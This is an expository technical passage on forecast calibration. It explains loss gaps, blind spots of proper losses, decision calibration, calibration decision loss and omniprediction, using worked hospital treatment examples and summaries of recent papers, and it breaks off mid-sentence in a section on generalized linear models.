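Cauchy–Schwarz is more useful when a few cases have very large weights. Suppose 99% of patients have a forecast of 0.2 and the rest have 0.001. Under log loss the largest weight is 6.9, but the root-mean-square weight is only about 1.5.

Both inequalities imply that the gap is small if the errors are small and the weights are moderate. But the gap can also be small when the errors are not, as Ben's forecasts show.

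### The loss a predictor expects of itself

For a proper loss, we can write the loss of a single forecast as the loss that the forecast implies plus a correction. Let H(v) be the expected loss of stating v when v is the true probability. The loss is a straight line in the label, with slope ∂ℓ(v), and it has the value H(v) when we put v itself in place of the label. So

ℓ(y, v) = H(v) + (y − v) · ∂ℓ(v).

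This much holds whether or not the loss is proper. Properness adds that the slope is the derivative of H. If the true probability is q, stating v must cost at least as much as stating q, so the line through H(v) can never lie below the curve H at any q. A line that touches a curve at one point and never goes below it is a tangent there. Therefore H is concave (it bends downwards everywhere) and

ℓ(y, v) = H(v) + (y − v) · H′(v).

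For squared loss, H(v) = v(1 − v) and H′(v) = 1 − 2v. For the treatment decision, H(v) is the smaller of 3v, the expected loss from waiting, and 1 − v, the expected loss from treating. Its slope is 3 below the cut-off of 1/4 and −1 above it. H has a corner at the cut-off, where any slope between −1 and 3 can be used. Because H is concave, the weight of a proper loss never rises as the forecast rises.

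H(p(x)) is the predictor's self-estimate of its loss, which Gollakota and colleagues call self-entropy. For each case, the real loss minus the self-estimate is (y − p(x)) · H′(p(x)), and the loss gap is the average of these differences. For example, if the predictor gives a patient a 0.2 probability of infection, the self-estimate under squared loss is 0.16 and H′(0.2) is 0.6. The real loss is 0.64 if the patient has an infection, which is higher by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 0.04 if not, which is lower by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the true probability is 0.2, these differences average to zero.

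Medical statisticians have used the squared-loss version since 1986, when Spiegelhalter built a calibration test on it. Zhu and colleagues explain that the test divides the total of (y − p)(1 − 2p) by the standard deviation it would have if the forecasts were calibrated. With 100 patients at Anna's clinic and outcomes exactly at their expected rates, the total is 12 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the result is 5, far outside what chance would produce. For Ben the total is 0, so the test detects no miscalibration, even though the chance of no infections among 50 patients with a true risk of 0.2 is about 1 in 70,000.

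The comparison also makes sense when the outcome is a whole passage of text instead of a 0 or 1. A language model's self-estimate of log loss is its entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability it gives to text it generated itself. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared this entropy with log loss on text that people wrote, using four families of models from 2023 and 2024. For models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), the entropy was much higher than the log loss, so the gap was negative, and it widened as the passages got longer. Larger models did only slightly better on encyclopedia articles and stories.

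The usual fix is to stop the model from choosing unlikely words. This lowers the entropy, but Cao and colleagues note that it also raises the log loss on human text. The entropy and the log loss therefore move closer together partly because the model predicts worse.

### Blind spots

The forecast of 1/2 for everyone, which passed every efficient test, had a loss gap of zero under squared loss. The gap would have been zero for any labels, because the weight at 1/2 is zero, so it can't be used to check whether a forecast of 1/2 was right. If a predictor gives 1/2 to everyone and 90% of patients turn out to have an infection, the average error is 0.4 and the gap is still 0. A forecast of 0.9 for everyone would have cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.09.

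Gollakota and colleagues call a forecast p a blind spot when H′(p) = 0. Every strictly proper loss, meaning one for which the true probability is the only best forecast, has a single blind spot. For log loss it is also at 1/2, where the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for either label. Casacuberta and colleagues call any action with the same loss under both labels a *neutral action*, even if it isn't a forecast.

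Errors near a blind spot add little to the gap. At a forecast of 0.45 the squared-loss weight is 0.1, so an error of 0.3 there contributes only 0.03. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) treats this as an advantage of Spiegelhalter's test, because it holds that miscalibration matters most for forecasts close to 0 or 1. But where miscalibration matters most depends on the decision. If a doctor uses a cut-off of 1/2 to choose between treating and waiting, errors near 1/2 can change the choice, and the test gives those errors the least weight.

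The blind spot moves if we change the loss. Adding a constant b to the loss on every case with label 1 keeps a proper loss proper and raises every weight by b. For squared loss the weight becomes 1 + b − 2p, so with b = 0.5 the blind spot is at 0.75. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar result by averaging over patients with different cut-offs. In one of their examples, the cut-offs cluster around 1/8, where a missed case does seven times as much harm as a needless treatment, and the weight is zero at a forecast of about 0.30. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using a few strictly proper losses with different blind spots.

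### What one small gap shows, and why one loss is not enough

A small gap for one loss shows that one weighted average of the errors is close to zero. This is enough for someone budgeting for a decision with the costs in that loss, because the self-estimate is close to the real average loss even if the forecasts are wrong in ways that cancel. But a seller whose model goes to many hospitals can't infer anything from that gap about a buyer with other costs, because those costs give the same errors different weights.

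The three zeros in Ben's column show that trying more losses at random is a poor way to deal with this. Zhu and colleagues use Schervish's 1989 result that any proper loss that is zero for a certain and correct forecast is a weighted average of the losses from simple treatment decisions. There is one decision for each cut-off c, where a needless treatment has loss c and a missed case has loss 1 − c. Squared loss gives every cut-off between 0 and 1 the same weight, so its gap is an average of the gaps for all these decisions, which can also cancel. For Ben's forecasts, the gap is −0.05 at a cut-off of 1/4 and +0.05 at 3/4.

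*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses "V-shaped" losses, whose weight is +1 for forecasts below a threshold and −1 above it. The weight of a proper loss never rises with the forecast, so any such weight between −1 and 1 is a mixture of these single downward steps. If the gap is at most ε for every threshold, it is therefore at most ε for every proper loss with weights between −1 and 1.

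No single threshold gives both Anna and Ben a nonzero gap. With the threshold at 0.5, the weights are −1 at 0.8 and +1 at 0.2, so Anna has a gap of 0.2 and Ben has a gap of 0. With the threshold at 0.1, both weights are −1, so the gap is the average error with its sign reversed, which is 0.2 for Ben and 0 for Anna. A calibrated predictor would have a gap of zero at every threshold.

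## When can a decision maker trust the loss a forecast predicts?

A hospital that budgets from its forecasts needs the loss gap to be small only for actions that are best responses to the forecast. Gopalan and colleagues, in their 2023 work on loss minimization, call this condition decision OI. It requires the loss gap for best responses to lie between −ε and ε for every loss in a given family, where ε is the tolerance.

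Two patients with the same forecast get the same best response, so the weight ∂ℓ(k(p(x))) depends on the record only through the forecast, and we can write it as w(p(x)). *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) uses this to treat decision OI as a form of weighted calibration, which requires E[w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))] to be near zero for every weight function w in a chosen class.

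### Why calibration removes the gap

Take all the patients with forecast v. They have the same weight w(v), so together they contribute w(v) times their average error, which is E[y | p(x) = v] − v. Averaging over the forecast values gives

loss gap = E[w(p(x)) · (E[y | p(x)] − p(x))].

If the predictor is calibrated, the second factor is zero at every forecast value, so the gap is zero for every bounded loss. The loss has to be bounded because the weights must be finite. Under log loss, which is unbounded, a single infection among patients with a forecast of 0 makes the real loss infinite.

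If a predictor is only roughly calibrated, the earlier bound limits the gap to at most the largest weight times the expected calibration error. Gopalan and Hu show that this is the best possible bound if the weights can be any numbers between −1 and 1. A weight of +1 wherever the forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high makes the gap equal to the expected calibration error.

But that weight may have to switch back and forth many times as the forecast rises, while the weight of a best response never rises with the forecast, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the forecasts 0.41, 0.42 and so on up to 0.50 are equally common, and the infection rate is alternately 0.10 above and 0.10 below the forecast. The expected calibration error is 0.10. Suppose also that a hospital uses a cut-off of 0.45, where a needless treatment has loss 0.45 and a missed case has loss 0.55.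 The errors cancel both among the patients who wait and among those who get treatment, so the hospital's actual loss equals the 0.235 per patient it expects. The gap between expected and actual loss is at most 0.01 at any other cut-off.

### No surprise and no regret

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that calibration gives anyone who best-responds to a forecast. "No surprises" means the real loss equals the loss the forecast implies. "No regrets" means no other function from forecasts to actions has a lower real loss.

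Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof of the second guarantee. In this report's terms, let σ be any function that turns a forecast into an action. If the predictor is calibrated, then

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, σ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, σ(p(x)))].

The inequality holds because best responses are optimal in the simulated world. Both equalities hold because the gap is zero for any action that depends only on the forecast. A hospital that has checked only its own best responses knows that the first equality holds but not whether the second does, so it can't conclude that it has no regret.

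For the ten forecasts above, the predicted loss of 0.235 at a cut-off of 0.45 is exactly right. But a doctor who knew about the alternating pattern would treat only the patients with forecasts of 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49, for a loss of 0.200. The regret is 0.035, about 15% of the loss, even though the surprise is zero.

The predicted loss can also be wrong when the decision is right. Suppose 8% of the 800 patients with a forecast of 0.05 had an infection, instead of 15%. Waiting would then be right, because 0.08 is below the hospital's cut-off of 0.1, but the expected loss per patient would be 0.72 instead of the predicted 0.45. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which studies decisions that depend on the weather, makes the related point that, for a given cost function, a forecast needs to be calibrated only where calibration matters for the decision.

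### A useless forecast can have neither surprise nor regret

The flat forecast of 0.18 for all 1,000 patients is calibrated. With a loss of 3 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment, the cut-off for treatment is 0.25, so no one is treated. The predicted loss is 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 per patient, which equals the real loss. There is also no regret, because everyone has the same forecast and the only other deterministic rule is to treat everybody, which has a loss of 0.82 per patient.

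The forecast by age, 0.30 for the 400 older patients and 0.10 for the 600 younger ones, is also calibrated. A hospital using it treats the older patients and lets the younger ones wait, for a loss of (280 + 180)/1,000 = 0.46 per patient. The hospital can trust the loss that either forecast predicts, but the loss with the flat forecast is 0.08 higher per patient. The no-regret guarantee compares the best response only with other uses of the same forecast, so it doesn't cover a comparison with a doctor who also looks at the patient's age.

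If the hospital knows that both forecasts are calibrated, it can compare their predicted losses, 0.54 and 0.46, and choose between them before any outcome arrives. Zhao and colleagues mention being able to evaluate a predictor on unlabelled data as a benefit of accurate loss estimates. But the comparison is dangerous without a check on calibration, because a forecaster who gives every patient a probability of 0 or 1 predicts a loss of zero, and the hospital would always choose that forecaster.

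### From small gaps back to calibration

Suppose a hospital finds no gap for any treatment decision, whatever the cut-off. Must the forecasts be calibrated? For the simple treatment decision with cut-off c, the weight is 1 − c (the loss of a missed case) for patients who wait and −c for those who get treatment. So

gap at c = E[(y − p(x)) · 1{p(x) < c}] − c · E[y − p(x)],

where 1{p(x) < c} is 1 for forecasts below c and 0 for the others. Assume that the forecasts take finitely many values. While c moves between two neighbouring values, the same patients wait, so the first term stays fixed. The second term changes unless the average error is zero. If the gap is zero for every c, the average error must therefore be zero, and so must the total error below every cut-off. Raising the cut-off past one forecast value adds only the errors at that value, so these must be zero as well. The predictor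 is calibrated.

When the gaps are small but not zero, the average error can be larger than the gaps. If every forecast is at least 0.2, a hospital with a cut-off of 0.2 treats everyone, and its gap is −0.2 times the average error. A gap of at most 0.01 at that cut-off would still allow an average error of 0.05. Okoroafor and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ±1 weights of the V-shaped losses. Each of these is twice the weight above plus the constant 2c − 1, where c is the cut-off. They prove that, over all losses with values between −1 and 1, the largest gap for best responses is between one and two times the largest error for these threshold weights. They call the resulting condition proper calibration.

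So having small gaps for every decision is equivalent to a weaker form of calibration than having a small expected calibration error. For the ten alternating forecasts, no threshold error is above 0.02, although the expected calibration error is 0.10. The weaker condition is also much easier to check. From T cases, we can estimate the largest threshold error to within about 1/√T. Gopalan and Hu note that estimating the expected calibration error can take a number of cases that grows with the square root of the number of possible records.

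### Decision calibration

A forecast of a yes-or-no outcome is a single number, and a treatment decision depends on which side of a threshold it falls. A model that sorts skin lesions into seven conditions gives a list of seven probabilities. Full calibration, also called distribution calibration, requires that among images with the same list q, each condition occurs with the frequency given in q. Even if we round every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven conditions and about 3 × 10²³ for a thousand categories, so hardly any list would occur often enough to check.

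Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration to avoid this. Fix a set of losses. A predictor is decision calibrated for the set if, for every loss ℓ in it and the best response δ to any loss in the set with the same actions,

E[ℓ(y, δ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(ỹ, δ(p(x)))].

Decision OI requires this only when δ is the best response for ℓ. Decision calibration also requires it when one hospital's costs are applied to the actions another hospital would take. This gives the last equality in the proof of no regret, as long as σ is the best response of another user in the set. A seller could advertise the set, so that a hospital whose loss is in it would know that it could predict its own loss and would not do better by acting as if it had another listed hospital's costs.

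Several older notions turn out to be decision calibration for particular groups of users:

| Notion | Requirement | Equivalent to decision calibration for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | when the most likely condition has probability β, it is correct a fraction β of the time | users who name a condition (loss 1 if wrong) or abstain at a fixed loss |
| Classwise calibration | for each condition, among images that give it probability β, a fraction β have it | users who say yes or no to one condition, or abstain |
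| Distribution calibration | the full list of probabilities matches the outcome rates | all users |

For the first row, abstaining has the same loss whatever the label, so only images on which the user names a condition can produce a gap. A user who loses b by abstaining names the most likely condition when its probability is above 1 − b. The gap is the average difference between the stated probability and the accuracy on these images. If the gap is zero for every b, it is also zero for images whose highest probability falls between any two cut-offs, so the stated probabilities must match the accuracy at every level. A doctor choosing between surgery, a cream and no treatment isn't this kind of user, so confidence calibration guarantees little to that doctor.

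Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, illustrate the choice between notions of calibration with a warning system in Wisconsin's public schools. The system forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and officials sort the pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The forecasts are not calibrated, and within each category the average forecast does not match the graduation rate. But pupils in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the others, so the label correctly identifies pupils at higher risk. Derr and colleagues point out that whether the officials can predict the loss from putting pupils in the wrong category depends on which loss we use. An official who only wants to know whom to help first may not need to predict that loss.

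### Why a limited number of actions makes the test feasible

If each user has K actions, a user's rule splits the possible forecasts into K regions, one for each action. Every image in a region has the same weight for each condition, so the gap depends on only K average errors, one for each region, however many distinct forecasts there are. Zhao and colleagues show that for a fixed rule, the largest gap over all losses of a given size is the sum of the lengths of these K average errors.

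The boundaries between regions are also flat, because the expected loss of an action is linear in the probabilities. Testing decision calibration for every user with K actions therefore means searching all divisions with flat boundaries for one in which the errors don't cancel. With C conditions and N labelled images, the measured errors are within about K^(3/2) · C/√N of the true ones for all divisions at once, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the number of images needed is polynomial in K, C and 1/ε.

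The bound is loose in practice. With three actions and a thousand categories, it doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 27 million images. But it establishes that the number of images required depends on the number of actions and categories, not on the number of distinct forecasts.

For a single user with K actions, decision calibration is as useful as distribution calibration, because we can replace each forecast with the average forecast over all cases in which the user takes the same action. That leaves at most K different forecasts, which are calibrated and lead to the same actions as before. In the example with ten alternating forecasts and a cut-off of 0.45, the forecasts become 0.425 for the patients who wait and 0.475 for the others, which are exactly the infection rates in the two groups.

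### The skin-lesion and ImageNet experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in 2021 on HAM10000, a dataset of skin-lesion images in seven categories. They trained a neural network that was about 90% accurate. They then recalibrated it on around 15% of the images by repeatedly correcting the worst calibration violation, and kept 10% for testing. In one illustration, a hospital chose between treatment and no treatment under a loss based on medical knowledge. The real loss was generally much higher than the predicted loss before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards.

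They also drew 500 random losses, with each entry from a normal distribution, and measured the gap relative to the size of the loss. With three actions, both the average and the worst gap fell, and the procedure converged in about five steps. It reduced the gaps more than Dirichlet calibration, an existing method. All the methods started from forecasts already adjusted by temperature scaling, which changes a model's overall confidence with one number. Recalibration raised accuracy on the test set by 0.40 ± 0.08% and slightly improved the decision loss. With five actions, the method began to overfit sooner.

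ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was a harder test because it has 1,000 categories. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated pretrained networks on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000. The gap still shrank, though by less and with more overfitting than with 10 categories. Accuracy rose by about 0.30%. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 categories, but with 1,000 its gap was too large to fit on the plot.

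These networks are old, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current models. They show that correcting the forecasts for every user who chooses among a few actions can work with far fewer images than the theory requires. However, random losses represent hospitals' losses poorly, because real treatment losses tend to be lopsided in the same direction, with a missed cancer worse than a needless biopsy. A method that does well on average over random losses might still do badly on those.

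### Measuring miscalibration by its cost to decision makers

The expected calibration error treats an error of 0.05 the same way wherever it occurs, but a decision maker loses nothing from an error that doesn't change an action. In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by the harm it does. The calibration decision loss is the largest regret that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have from best-responding to the forecast, compared with the best function from forecasts to actions. It is zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated. In general,

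(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error.

Gopalan and Hu give an example near each end. Suppose a forecaster always says 0.50 and the true rate is 0.55. Someone who has to guess the outcome has no reason to prefer either guess and may choose 0, which is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. The regret is 0.10. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is too high by 0.05. For any cut-off, only the cases with forecasts less than 0.05 above it, about one in twenty, get the wrong action, and for most of them the two actions are nearly equally good. The calibration decision loss is about 0.0025. Both forecasters have an expected calibration error of 0.05, but the first can cause a decision maker forty times as much regret.

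Nobody can estimate the calibration decision loss from a finite sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, using perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a sample is different, so some function chosen in hindsight maps each one to the outcome that occurred. Under squared loss, the regret in the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, even though the true regret is zero. We can check a guarantee against surprise for every loss with a modest sample, but not a guarantee against regret for every loss.

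One remedy is to compare the best response with fewer alternatives. Gopalan and colleagues define a calibration decision loss relative to a family of functions that adjust the forecast before the decision maker responds to it. They prove that this loss can be estimated when the family meets a formal condition for simplicity. The family of functions that never fall as the forecast rises meets this condition, but the family of all functions that change gradually does not.

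Comparing only cut-offs can miss some regret. For the ten alternating forecasts, no other cut-off does better than 0.45, so a decision maker who can only move the cut-off has no regret. The regret of 0.035 appears only if the alternatives include treating at 0.41, waiting at 0.42 and so on. Whether this matters depends on whether such patterns are plausible. It would be strange for infection risk to jump up and down with every hundredth of the forecast. But such a pattern could easily arise if a hospital pools forecasts from two vendors, one of which always reports odd hundredths.

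Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the alternatives and change how the decision maker responds. The decision maker rounds the forecast to a multiple of 1/m, choosing at random between the two nearest multiples so that the average stays the same, and then best-responds to the rounded number. With m = 32, a forecast of 0.30 becomes 10/32 with probability 0.6 and 9/32 with probability 0.4. Many patients share each rounded forecast, so it can be checked against their outcomes. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses the m that balances the rounding error against the remaining miscalibration. If this measure is at most α, the regret from responding in this way is at most 4α.

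The new measure's estimation error shrinks like log T/√T for calibrated forecasts, whereas the error of the older approach of binning forecasts and measuring calibration error shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). If the constants in the two bounds were equal, the new measure's bound would be smaller only for samples larger than about 20 million, so the experiments are better evidence for ordinary sample sizes. In most of them, the new measure varied least from sample to sample, and it still tracked regret when the best adjustment of the forecasts was not monotone. The factor of 4 is a more serious limitation, because a measured value of 0.05 guarantees only that the regret is at most 0.20, on a scale where the worst decision has a loss of 1.

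### Acting on a forecast that is only partly calibrated

A hospital may know that its forecasts pass some calibration tests but not whether they pass others. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies how the hospital should act to get the best worst-case result over all true infection rates consistent with the tests it knows about. If it knows only that the forecasts are right on average, it should ignore the individual forecasts and choose one action for everybody, based on the average forecast. If it knows that they are right on average within each of several bins, it should choose one action for each bin, based on that bin's average forecast.

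If the forecasts are right on average among the patients who get each action, which is decision calibration for a single hospital, then no rule has a lower worst-case loss than the best response to the forecast. The best response has no gap between its predicted and actual loss, so its loss is the same under all the infection rates that are consistent with the tests. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other rule does better. This argument uses only the zero gap for the hospital's own loss, so a hospital that can trust its predicted loss, and knows nothing else about the errors, has a reason to follow the forecast. In the alternating example, the doctor who gained 0.035 needed to know the pattern. If the pattern ran the other way, the same rule would do worse than the best response.

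When decision calibration fails, a cautious decision rule can help, at least against an opponent. Kiyani and colleagues trained small neural networks on two public data sets to predict daily bike rentals and California house prices. The decision was how much staff or money to commit. Training with squared loss makes the errors of such networks roughly uncorrelated with their forecasts, and they derived the cautious rule from that property alone.

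| Average utility (higher is better) | Bikes, best response | Bikes, cautious rule | Houses, best response | Houses, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Outcomes chosen to hurt the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, acting cautiously gave about 2% less utility than the best response for bikes and 4% less for houses. When the researchers altered the outcomes to be as bad as possible for the best response, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts, acting cautiously gave about 5% and 7% more. No one had observed such changes in bike rentals or house prices. A hospital that expects next year's patients to resemble this year's would do slightly better by following the forecast.

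## What does a small gap promise against rival decision rules?

The no-regret guarantee doesn't cover a doctor who ignores a forecast that gives every patient a probability of 0.18 and instead treats everyone over seventy. With losses of 3 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment, this doctor's total loss is 460, compared with 540 for a hospital that follows the forecast.

A rival is any rule c that picks an action c(x) from the record in this way. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked for one predictor that does as well as a whole class C of rivals under many losses at once. A predictor is an omnipredictor, up to a tolerance δ, if

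E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ for every loss ℓ in a family and every c in C.

The seller trains the predictor once, without knowing the loss, while the rival can be whichever rule in C is best for that loss. For example, the same forecast of an infectious disease might be used to decide who can go out for a stroll and who can work in a nursing home, although mistakes in the two decisions have very different consequences.

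The true probability p* is an omnipredictor for every class, because no rule has a lower loss than the best response to it. If every function of the record counts as a rival, hardly any other predictor qualifies. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that the largest shortfall over proper losses between 0 and 1 is then at least (E|p − p*|)² / 210, where E|p − p*| is the predictor's average distance from the truth. With ten numerical features and no assumption except that risk changes gradually, that distance shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12) in the number of patients n. For a million patients, this is 0.32, up to a constant factor. So C has to be a limited class, such as simple rules based on age and temperature.

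### The test

In their 2023 work on loss minimization, Gopalan and colleagues turn each pair of a loss and a rival into a test:

u(x, y) = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))).

This is the rival's loss minus the loss of the best response, so its average is the lead of the best response over the rival. Loss OI requires the lead to be nearly the same on real and simulated labels:

|E[u(x, y)] − E[u(x, ỹ)]| ≤ ε for every loss ℓ in the family and every c in C.

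For the flat forecast and the doctor who treats everyone over seventy, the losses are as follows.

| | Simulated labels | Real labels | Gap per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response: treat nobody | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| Rival: treat the over-seventies | 652 | 460 | −0.192 |
| Lead of the best response | 112 | −80 | −0.192 |

On simulated labels, 18% of the 400 older patients have an infection, so the doctor treats 328 of them needlessly and leaves the 108 infected younger patients untreated, for a loss of 328 + 324 = 652. In reality, 30% of the older patients have an infection. A hospital that trusted the flat forecast would expect its loss per patient to be 0.112 lower than the doctor's, but it would actually be 0.080 higher.

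### Why loss OI gives omniprediction

The proof takes two steps. On simulated labels no rule has a lower loss than the best response, so its lead over every rival is at least zero:

E[u(x, ỹ)] ≥ 0.

By loss OI, the lead on real labels is at most ε lower:

E[u(x, y)] ≥ E[u(x, ỹ)] − ε ≥ −ε.

This means E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε, so p is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε. The only assumption about the loss is that it has a best response.

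Omniprediction requires only that the lead not fall much below zero, whereas loss OI also requires it to be close to the simulated lead. This helps a hospital decide whether to replace its current protocol, because it can calculate the simulated lead from the forecasts and its own losses before any cultures come back. The forecast of 0.30 for the older patients and 0.10 for the younger ones matches the infection rate in each group. If a missed infection and an unnecessary treatment each have a loss of 1, the hospital should treat nobody. It would expect a loss of 180, compared with 340 for treating the over-seventies, and both figures match the real losses. If a missed infection has a loss of 3 instead, the best response is to treat the over-seventies, which is the same as the rival rule, so the two tie at 460.

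### Splitting the lead into two gaps

The lead is a difference between two losses, so the change in the lead is a difference between two loss gaps:

E[u(x, y)] − E[u(x, ỹ)] = (gap of the rival) − (gap of the best response).

Decision OI keeps the best response's gap within ε₁ of zero. Hypothesis OI keeps every rival's gap within ε₂ of zero, for every loss in the family. By the triangle inequality, the two gaps differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂, so a predictor with both properties satisfies loss OI with that tolerance.

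For the flat forecast, the whole change of −0.192 comes from the rival's gap. For the purchased forecast from the first example, most of the change came from the best response, whose gap was 0.72, while the gap for treating everyone was −0.08. The best response's lead over treating everyone therefore changed by −0.08 − 0.72 = −0.80 per patient, from 0.40 on simulated labels to −0.40 on real ones.

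The two gaps can also cancel. The extra cost of a longer stay for every infected patient raised the best response's gap earlier, but it changes a rival's gap by the same amount, so the best response's lead stays the same. A hospital that only wants to choose between the forecast and its old protocol can ignore such costs.

The gaps can hurt that hospital only if the best response does worse on real labels than on simulated ones, or if the rival rule does better on real labels than on simulated ones. The flat forecast failed in the second way, by overstating the loss of the doctor's rule.

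### Hypothesis OI is a form of multiaccuracy

The gap formula applies to rivals as well as best responses:

gap of the rival = E[(y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(c(x))].

This is the multiaccuracy error for the weighting ∂ℓ(c(x)), the discrete derivative of the loss at the rival's action. Hypothesis OI with tolerance ε is therefore equivalent to multiaccuracy with tolerance ε for all these weightings, one for each loss and rival.

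In the example, the weight is −1 for older patients, whom the doctor treats, and 3 for younger ones. The flat forecast is too low by 0.12 for the 40% who are older and too high by 0.08 for the 60% who are younger, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.12 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.08) × 3 = −0.192, as in the table.

Calibration already keeps the gap small for the best response under every bounded loss. The further requirements for a family of losses depend on how complex the weightings ∂ℓ(c(x)) are.

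### What each family of losses requires

**Generalized linear models.** These are the statistician's standard models, including linear and logistic regression. Each one computes a score t, which is a weighted sum of features, and converts it into a probability with an increasing transfer function g′. To fit the score, we minimise the matching loss

ℓ(y, t) = g(t) − y · t,

where g is the integral of the transfer function. The term g(t) is the same for both labels, so it cancels and leaves ∂ℓ(t) = −t, whatever the transfer function. The weighting is minus the rival's own score, and the error averaged with a weighted sum of features is the same weighted sum of the errors for each feature. So ordinary multiaccuracy for the features is enough. If it holds with tolerance α, and the weights in the score add up to at most B in absolute value, every rival's gap is at most Bα.

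Linear regression has g′(t) = t. Its matching loss, t²/2 − yt, differs from half the squared loss only by y²/2, which doesn't depend on the action. In logistic regression, the best response to a forecast p is the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which is unbounded, so calibration alone doesn't control the gap. Gopalan and colleagues therefore clip the scores. Clipping at ±4.6, which corresponds to forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99, adds at most about 0.01 to the loss. If the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both 0.01 and B = 5, the log loss of the best response exceeds that of the best logistic regression by at most 0.046 + 0.05 + 0.01, or about 0.11. This guarantee is loose, since always forecasting 1/2 gives a log loss of only 0.69.

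**Yes-or-no rules.** If a rival can only treat or wait, ∂ℓ(c(x)) takes just two values, so it has the form a · c(x) + b. For weights between −1 and 1, |a| + |b| is at most 3. Multiaccuracy for the rules themselves, with tolerance α, therefore keeps every rival's gap below 3α, and calibration adds at most another α. This holds for every loss with weights in that range. A hospital choosing between two treatments therefore needs to ask a seller only for calibrated multiaccuracy, as long as its old protocol is among the rules in C.

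**Lipschitz losses.** Here the rival's action is a number between −1 and 1, such as a dose on a rescaled range. A loss is Lipschitz if changing the action changes the loss by at most a proportionate amount. Gopalan and colleagues assume that ∂ℓ changes by no more than the action does, cut the range into intervals of width α, and replace ∂ℓ by its value at the middle of each interval, which changes ∂ℓ by at most α/2. For each interval, the predictor then has to be right on average, to within α², on the patients whose action under the rival falls in that interval. There are 2/α intervals, so their errors add up to at most 2α. For α = 0.1, there are 20 intervals with a tolerance of 0.01 on each, and the gap is at most 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.

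**All bounded losses.** Without the Lipschitz condition, a loss can treat neighbouring doses completely differently, and the weighting can be any function of the rival's action with values between −1 and 1. By the same argument as for the expected calibration error, the largest gap is

E|E[y − p(x) | c(x)]|.

The only difference is that we group patients by the rival's action instead of by the forecast. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* uses an equivalent definition of multiaccuracy, which requires the pair (c(x), label) to have nearly the same distribution with real labels as with simulated ones. A rival's loss is a function of that pair, so if the pair's distribution barely changes, the average of any loss between 0 and 1 barely changes too.

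This condition can be much harder to meet than ordinary multiaccuracy. If C contains weighted sums of features, the predictor must also be right on average for every group defined by such a sum exceeding a threshold. For decision trees it is no harder, because any function of a tree's output is another tree of the same size with new numbers at its leaves.

The table collects these results and adds one for the fourth-power loss, whose discrete derivative is a cubic polynomial in the action. In every row, the expected calibration error is at most α. D is the largest score the best response uses, and "bounded" means the weights lie between −1 and 1.

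| Losses | Rivals | The forecast must be right on average, within α, when weighted by | Loss OI tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | scores with total weight at most B | each feature | (D + B)α |
| All bounded | yes-or-no rules | each rule | 4α |
| (y − a)⁴/4 | numerical actions | the action, its square and its cube | 4α |
| Lipschitz | numerical actions | membership of each interval of actions (within α²) | 4α |
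| All bounded | numerical actions | every function of the action | 2α |

Calibration can also require more data than omniprediction does. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, even if C contains a single feature, no method can guarantee that the expected calibration error and the multiaccuracy error both shrink faster than n^(−2/5). Omniprediction for proper losses is possible with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2). With 100,000 patients, and ignoring constants, the two rates give errors of 0.010 and 0.003. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the difference arises only because the result measures calibration by the expected calibration error. Proper calibration together with multiaccuracy allows the faster rate.

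### A right-angled triangle

For generalized linear models, loss OI has a geometric form. Let q(x) be the rival model's forecast, which is its score after the transfer function. Let D(v, q) be the extra expected loss from acting on q when the true probability is v. For linear regression this is (v − q)²/2. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, when the transfer function is strictly increasing, a predictor satisfies loss OI with tolerance ε exactly when

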